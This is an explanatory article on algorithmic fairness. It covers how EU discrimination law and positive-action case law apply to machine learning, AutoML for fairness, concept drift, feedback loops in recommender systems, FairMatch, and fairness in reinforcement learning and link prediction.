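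Even this first branch, between direct and indirect discrimination, is unreliable. The Court of Justice of the EU treats discrimination based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inseparable from sex. But it did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin when a lender demanded extra identity checks from an EU citizen born outside the EU. A recruiting tool that Amazon developed and abandoned penalized résumés that mentioned a women's chess team, and Weerts and colleagues can't say for certain which kind of discrimination that would have been.

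The next branch would depend on the size of the gap, but the court has set no threshold. It found that a minimum height of 1.70 meters for police applicants disadvantaged far more women than men. In another case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a requirement of two years' employment, and the court thought this did not, on the face of it, show a considerable difference. The court rarely relies on statistics, and in some cases its reasoning has depended on whether a rule reinforces existing inequality.

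If there is a disadvantage, the employer or bank can still try to justify it. A model's accuracy might count as a justification, though a weak one if prejudice has distorted the labels used to measure it. Weerts and colleagues conclude that no single measure or threshold can determine whether a model complies with the law, because judges weigh the circumstances of each case and their interpretation of the law changes over time.

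The court has been clearer about leveling down. In *Cresco*, a case about religious holidays, it ruled that an employer couldn't restore equality by taking a benefit away from the favored workers and had to extend it to the others. A developer who closes a gap by refusing more people in the better-off group therefore goes against this case law and also faces the moral objection.

Weerts (2026) has since taken up the argument in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report commissioned by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The report draws on the literature and on interviews with 14 data professionals in the public and semi-public sector. She states that quantitative measures can never replace a court's weighing of the context. The Dutch government and the city of Amsterdam have issued guidance since 2021, but she finds that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far the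 measures overlap with the legal test.

### Preventing discrimination or positive action?

Developers also face a legal risk if they do intervene. Müller (2023) argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning as 'Algorithmic Positive Action'* that group measures such as demographic parity closely resemble quotas. Enforcing such a measure may give different scores to two people who differ in a protected characteristic and previously received the same score. A court could regard this as positive action, the EU's term for measures that favor a disadvantaged group. EU law permits positive action but doesn't generally require it, and the Court of Justice has been strict about quotas.

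*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how strictly the EU's Court of Justice limits positive action, meaning measures that favour an underrepresented group. In *Kalanke* (1995), an employer had promoted a woman over an equally qualified man because women were underrepresented at that pay level. The court ruled against the employer's policy because it gave women automatic priority. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar policy that allowed exceptions for reasons specific to an individual man. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a university policy of hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

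Weerts and colleagues agree with Müller that few fairness methods would pass these tests if courts treated them as quotas. A tie-breaker might pass. An employer could treat candidates whose scores differ by no more than 0.05 as equally qualified and prefer those from the underrepresented group, as long as someone reviews each case and can decide otherwise. Müller thinks the law is more permissive at the start of a career, because in *Badeck* (2000) the court allowed fixed quotas for traineeships and job interviews. That could matter a great deal for software that only selects people for interviews.

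The disagreement is about whether these methods are positive action. Weerts and colleagues say that this label often depends on a false assumption that the system was neutral before anyone corrected it. They describe three versions of this mistake.

The data may not be neutral. If a hospital uses past healthcare costs to predict who needs care, it will underestimate the needs of people who had poor access to care. Correcting this underestimate does not give them an advantage.

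Another mistake is to assume that the model is neutral, when it may be less accurate for some groups. Heart disease can look different in women, so a model that takes sex into account may diagnose women more accurately without becoming less accurate for men.

Basing decisions on accurate predictions does not make them neutral, though people also assume it does. The Austrian employment service predicted job seekers' chances of finding work, gave less support to those with the best and the worst prospects, and called the system objective. Sweden uses similar predictions to give more support to those with the worst prospects.

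This argument doesn't justify every method. Weerts and colleagues think that enforcing demographic parity is a poor remedy for biased labels, because the algorithm has no information about which labels are wrong. Enforcing parity may also overcorrect and become positive action. They would rather predict a different outcome or collect better data.

Their distinction matches the two kinds of labels in the 2013 chapter. Correcting labels that were distorted by prejudiced decisions prevents discrimination. Equalizing outcomes when the labels accurately record an unequal society, as incomes may, comes closer to positive action. The early methods treat both cases alike, though a court might not. But Weerts and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial, since it depends on which state of society one takes as the baseline. They propose a legal duty to take active steps against algorithmic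 discrimination, which would make the distinction less important.

Their best legal support is a 2023 ruling on Breeze, a Dutch dating app that shows each user only a few profiles a day. Breeze suspected that its algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often, even though the algorithm had no access to photographs or data on ethnicity. It reasoned that the algorithm favored popular profiles, and that light-skinned users' profiles would be more popular because most users were light-skinned and people often prefer to date within their own ethnic group. Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust the algorithm, and the institute answered that it had to. The institute said this would not be positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

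The ruling is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out that the institute's decisions are advisory and that it accepted Breeze's assumptions without citing research, though they find studies that make the assumptions plausible. Breeze also offered no justification for the difference, so the institute never decided whether the discrimination was illegal. The EU court could still agree with Müller.

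To check for such bias, a company may need the data that privacy law protects most. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process data on characteristics such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

### What software can take over

*Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023), which Pechenizkiy co-wrote, examines how much automated machine learning (AutoML) can help if no formula settles what is fair. An AutoML system takes a dataset and a performance measure, tries many algorithms and settings, and returns the model that scores best. Some researchers have added fairness measures to the search.

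Weerts and colleagues would let such systems select models, tune their settings and do much of the technical evaluation. This can work well. In one study they cite, tuning ordinary algorithms gave results at least as good as tuning algorithms designed for fairness. A system can also prevent common errors, for example by warning users when a group is too small for a reliable estimate.

They see advantages in searching for a range of models rather than fixing a fairness limit in advance. A fixed limit gives the user the most accurate model that meets it, while a range shows all the best trade-offs the search found, which the user can discuss with the people affected. The range also remains useful if the limit later changes.

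People still have to decide what the system is for. A city could use machine learning to find welfare fraud or to find residents who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied, and it can't make that choice by searching over models. People also have to examine how the data came about, decide which groups and measures matter, and consider remedies outside the model. For instance, if a risk assessment wrongly flags defendants, a court could reduce the harm by sending them to community service instead of jail.

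Users may trust the system too much and stop asking these questions. Weerts and colleagues therefore suggest building in friction, so that users have to stop and think before accepting a model. They also advise against enforcing demographic parity without carefully considering the social context and how the data were collected. An employer could satisfy demographic parity in interview invitations by inviting the least qualified women, few of whom would get past the interview.

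Weerts and colleagues criticize how researchers test these systems. Of nine earlier studies they list, none used more than four datasets, and seven used the Adult dataset, on which Pechenizkiy and his colleagues had tested their decision trees. Weerts and colleagues refuse to endorse using existing benchmarks to claim progress in fairness. They write that researchers who use these benchmarks to compare optimization methods should state clearly that this is not fairness research.

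## What happens to fairness when the data change?

Kamiran and colleagues tested their early classifiers on records held back from the dataset they had used for training. A discrimination score of zero on such a test doesn't guarantee a score of zero on next year's applicants, who may be different. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a diploma and nobody else. At first 60% of men and 60% of women have a diploma, so the score is 0. If the men's share rises to 75% over the next few years while the women's stays at 60%, the same model will have a score of 15 points.

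A different fairness measure wouldn't have protected the lender. Suppose that, regardless of sex, 90% of people with a diploma would repay a loan and 10% of people without one would. The rule satisfies equalized odds at first, but after the change it accepts 25% of the men who would default and 14% of the women who would. Its accuracy stays at 90%, so a lender who monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice this disparity.

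### Concept drift

Researchers call such changes concept drift. Pechenizkiy co-wrote *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), which ACM Computing Surveys published in 2014. The survey defines concept drift as a change over time in the joint distribution p(X, y), where X is the inputs and y is the outcome to be predicted. In real drift, p(y | X) changes, so the same inputs are now associated with a different outcome. In virtual drift, the mix of inputs p(X) changes but p(y | X) doesn't. In one of the survey's examples of real drift, a person reads property news while looking for an apartment. Once the reader has bought a home and wants a holiday, articles on holiday homes become relevant.

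The lender's problem is virtual drift, because a diploma predicts repayment as well as it did before. The survey mainly covers real drift, because from a predictive point of view, a model needs to adapt only to changes that affect the prediction decision. That is reasonable if the goal is accuracy, but a developer who also cares about demographic parity has to watch for changes in the inputs, even ones that look harmless.

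Gama and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which the model makes a prediction, the developer later learns the true outcome and measures the error, and the learning algorithm uses the new case to update the model. In lending, the developer may wait years for the true outcome, and never learns it for rejected applicants. A lender can still track demographic parity from the model's decisions alone, but needs to know who repaid to track equalized odds. The monitoring method in *FairCanary* (2021) avoids the delay by measuring shifts in the distribution of predictions.

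Pechenizkiy has studied both drift and fairness, but largely separately. He does not appear to have published a method for keeping a classifier fair under drift. Eindhoven University of Technology's project page lists eight fairness subprojects, none of them about drift. His 2025 papers listed on ML Anthology's page *Pechenizkiy, Mykola* include work on related problems, such as finding where a model performs badly and making image classifiers robust to corrupted images.

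Other researchers have studied fairness in changing data, partly with methods that Pechenizkiy and his colleagues developed. *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification* (2019) applies massaging and reweighing to data that arrive in chunks. If a chunk shows discrimination, the method corrects the chunk before using it to update the classifier. Two variants update the classifier only when they detect discrimination, so they adapt to drift more slowly.

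Another difficulty is deciding how much old data to keep. *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021) describes tests on synthetic data with sudden, gradual and recurring drift. After a sudden change, a window of the latest 500 cases was short enough to drop the outdated ones, but windows of 1,000 or more were not. The choice of window affected how much the classifier discriminated, and the effect was larger under gradual and recurring drift.

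There is still little evidence about what happens to fairness when the data change. *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (2025) calls fairness in stream learning "still largely under-explored". According to *Realistic Benchmarks for Fair Stream Learning* (2025), researchers mostly evaluate fair stream learning algorithms only on the fairness score each one optimizes, and they lack suitable test data. The paper proposes generating drifting streams from the causal relations in existing fairness datasets, so that researchers can control the drift and the bias.

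The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on newer data, but this can backfire if the old model influenced that data.

### Feedback loops in recommender systems

A recommender system suggests films, people watch some of them, and the system trains on what they watched. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020), which Pechenizkiy co-wrote, simulates this feedback loop using MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings of 3,706 films. The dataset's 4,331 men supplied 75% of the ratings, and its 1,709 women supplied the rest.

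Each round of the simulation began by training a recommender on 80% of the current ratings and producing a list for every user. The program then chose which films the user accepted, with a probability that fell with the film's position in the list:

acceptance probability = e^(α × rank), where α is negative

If α were −0.5, for instance, the user would have a 61% chance of accepting the first film and an 8% chance of accepting the fifth. The program estimated a rating for each accepted film from the user's past ratings, the film's average rating and random noise, then added the film to the user's profile before the next round. Mansoury and colleagues ran 20 rounds with each of three algorithms. One recommended the most popular films the user hadn't seen, one relied on users with similar tastes, and one, called BPR, learned hidden factors behind people's choices.

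With all three algorithms, the recommended films became more popular on average from round to round, and the rise was steepest with BPR. The system also recommended a smaller share of the catalog across all users. Users' profiles moved away from their initial mix of genres, and women's moved significantly further than men's. The two groups' profiles became much more alike, mostly because women's profiles approached the initial average of all users, which men dominated. Men's profiles moved slightly away from that average.

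Mansoury and colleagues point out that these changes are in the system's record of people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves. But the system recommends from that record, so a woman whose profile has drifted may get worse suggestions even though she still likes the same films.

Mansoury and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on women to women being a minority of the users and providing a minority of the ratings. Another possible reason is that the women had rated fewer films, an average of 144 each compared with 174 for the men, so adding the same number of films would change a typical woman's profile more, even if the recommendations suited both groups equally well. The simulation doesn't separate these explanations, though the researchers suggest grouping users by profile size in future work.

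They also give a formal argument for why popularity bias grows. If the data contain D ratings, and users add K films whose average popularity is θ higher than the data's average, that average rises by Kθ / (D + K). With 1,000 ratings, 100 additions and a θ of 22, the rise is 2. The argument assumes that the recommendations are always more popular than the data, and that this difference does not shrink too quickly. If it did, the recommendations in the next round could be less popular than those in the previous round.

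### How FairMatch gives neglected items more exposure

The same five researchers developed an algorithm that could counteract this concentration. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *FairMatch*, start with an ordinary recommender that produces a longer list than the user will see, for example 50 items instead of 10. FairMatch is a post-processing method that then chooses the final ten in four steps:

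1. It draws a graph with the items on one side and the users on the other, and links each item to every user whose long list contains it.
2. It gives each link a weight, α × visibility + (1 − α) × rank. Visibility is the number of users whose lists contain the item, rescaled to match the range of the ranks. A low weight means that few users would see the item and that it is near the top of this user's list.
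3. It treats the links as pipes whose capacity is their weight, and sends the same amount of flow into every item. Items with few or low-weight links can't pass it all on. If an item receives 15 units and its two links can carry 8 and 4, then 3 units flow back. The algorithm selects such items as candidates, removes them from the graph and repeats the process on what is left.
4. It replaces the most frequently recommended items in each user's original top ten with that user's candidates.

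A higher α should favor neglected items. (The discussion of the results has it the other way round, which contradicts the formula.)

The next table shows results for long lists of 50 items. Coverage is the share of all items that at least one user gets in the final ten. Precision is the share of recommended items that the user had rated in the held-back data. Epinions is a product review website, and ListRank is another recommender that learns hidden factors.

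| Data and recommender | Coverage before | Coverage after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions, similar users | 46.4% | 90.8% | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| Epinions, ListRank | 24.4% | 61.4% | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| MovieLens, similar users | 10.7% | 18.6% | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| MovieLens, ListRank | 14.0% | 30.0% | 0.152 | 0.138 |

Mansoury and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible "in some cases". The relative loss here ranges from 6% to 33%. An older graph method did about as well on some of these tests. In the first row, it reached 84.3% coverage with a precision of 0.041, so FairMatch gave up some accuracy for its extra coverage.

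A year later, *A Graph-based Approach for Mitigating Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to suppliers, such as the artists behind the albums on the music site Last.fm. The paper also introduced a stricter measure of coverage, because the ordinary one counts an item even if only one user gets it. Some of the gains are smaller by the stricter measure. With the similar-users recommender on Last.fm, the supplier version of FairMatch raised the share of artists recommended at least once from 58.8% to 89.5%, while precision fell from 0.080 to 0.073. But the share recommended at least five times rose only from 25.7% to 26.6%, so most of the artists who gained a place in someone's list were still recommended fewer than five times.

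The loss of precision may be overstated, since a user might like an obscure album they have never come across, but the test would count that recommendation as wrong. Mansoury and colleagues therefore wanted to test the reranked lists on real users.

FairMatch is fair to items and suppliers, which is different from being fair to women or ethnic minorities. In the 2021 Eindhoven University of Technology interview, Pechenizkiy said "the beautiful thing" was that it could also help distribute high-paying jobs fairly between men and women. The two FairMatch papers propose this as future work. They also don't test the algorithm in a feedback loop. Mansoury and colleagues expected methods that reduce popularity bias in each round to slow its growth over time, but left testing this for later too.

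### Fair decisions with unfair later effects

A decision can affect the future through retraining, and it can also change the people it concerns. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022), which Pechenizkiy co-wrote, argues that most fairness methods overlook the second effect because they treat each decision as a single event.

Pechenizkiy and his co-authors cite a model by Liu and colleagues in which common fairness criteria generally fail to improve a population's situation over time. In an invented example, a lender makes 100 extra loans to a disadvantaged group to reach demographic parity. Sixty borrowers repay, and each gains 50 points on their credit score. Forty default, and each loses 100 points. The borrowers lose 1,000 points overall, so fewer of them may qualify next time at the same cut-off.

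Kannan and colleagues describe how a fair decision can also do harm by indirectly making someone else's later decision unfair. For example, a college might accept lower test scores from one group to equalize admissions. An employer who knows this but can't see the scores may then expect less of that group's graduates and hire fewer of them.

Such effects can be good. Gajane and colleagues cite a review of affirmative action in hiring that found clear benefits for minority communities and little evidence of weaker performance. Minority physicians, for instance, are more likely to treat minority and low-income patients. In another model they discuss, the same fairness constraint had opposite effects depending on how people responded to the decisions.

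Reinforcement learning suits these problems because it can take delayed effects into account. The developer describes the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the rewards that follow. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The system then looks for a policy with a high total reward, and the reward can include a term for fairness.

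A system that learns by trial and error can also try options whose value is still uncertain. An ordinary hiring model tends to favor groups with a proven record, and the firm never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Gajane and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues of 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. An algorithm that also explored less familiar kinds of applicants more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic people among those selected for interview, and the estimated quality of the selected applicants rose. Ordinary supervised learning also improved quality but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The result is encouraging, but it comes from past records, and a system that learns on live applicants may perform poorly at the start.

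### Recommended links and tomorrow's network

Social networks have a similar loop, because a website that recommends friends helps to create the network it uses for its next recommendations. In *FairSNA*, Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2022) illustrate how the network affects the recommendations, using a Dutch school class of 17 girls and 9 boys whose network had 63 links. They removed about 10% of the links at random and used two standard formulas to predict which were missing. Both formulas gave lower scores to links between a girl and a boy than to links between two girls or two boys.

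One of the formulas, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of friends two people share by the number of different friends they have between them. Two pupils with five friends each score 3/7, or 0.43, if they share three of them, and 1/9, or 0.11, if they share one. Pupils who mostly befriend their own sex share few friends with pupils of the other sex. A site that recommends only high-scoring links will therefore suggest more friends of the same sex. If the pupils accept, the gap between same-sex and mixed-sex scores will be wider in the next round.

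The class is a snapshot, so it doesn't show that second round. For the longer-term effect, Saxena and colleagues rely on Stoica and colleagues, who found that recommendation algorithms worsen existing inequalities between men and women on Instagram. Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy developed one remedy, which uses separate cut-offs for links within and between communities. It made predictions of links between communities much more accurate. Repairing the whole network before making predictions is less practical, since real networks are large and keep changing.

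### What simulations can show about deployed systems

Mansoury and colleagues would have preferred to study the feedback loop on a live platform but had no access to one. Most of the research on long-term fairness has the same limitation. Gajane and colleagues note that the studies of long-term effects they describe rely solely on simulations with known parameters.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) explains that researchers can use simulations to isolate a mechanism, test what would have happened otherwise and follow a system for a long time. But the results depend heavily on how the researchers model people's choices. In the MovieLens simulation, users accepted films only from the recommended lists and never found one through a friend or a review. That assumption makes profiles converge more easily, so the simulation is good evidence that a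 loop can affect women more than men but weak evidence of how large the effect is on a real site.

Experiments with real users haven't settled the matter. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes conflicting findings, including large experiments that found no short-term filter-bubble effects on political attitudes. The findings may conflict partly because studies measure different things. A recommender can broaden what each person consumes while concentrating total demand. If ten people who each read two different little-known authors all add the same bestseller, everyone reads more widely, but the bestseller now makes up a third of their combined reading. The paper also cites simulations in which repeated recommendations gradually concentrate visitors in the same places.

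A rise in an item's popularity isn't necessarily unfair. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, points out that a feedback loop can bring a good item to more people. To judge a deployed system, researchers would have to find out whether an item became popular because of its quality or because the system kept recommending it.
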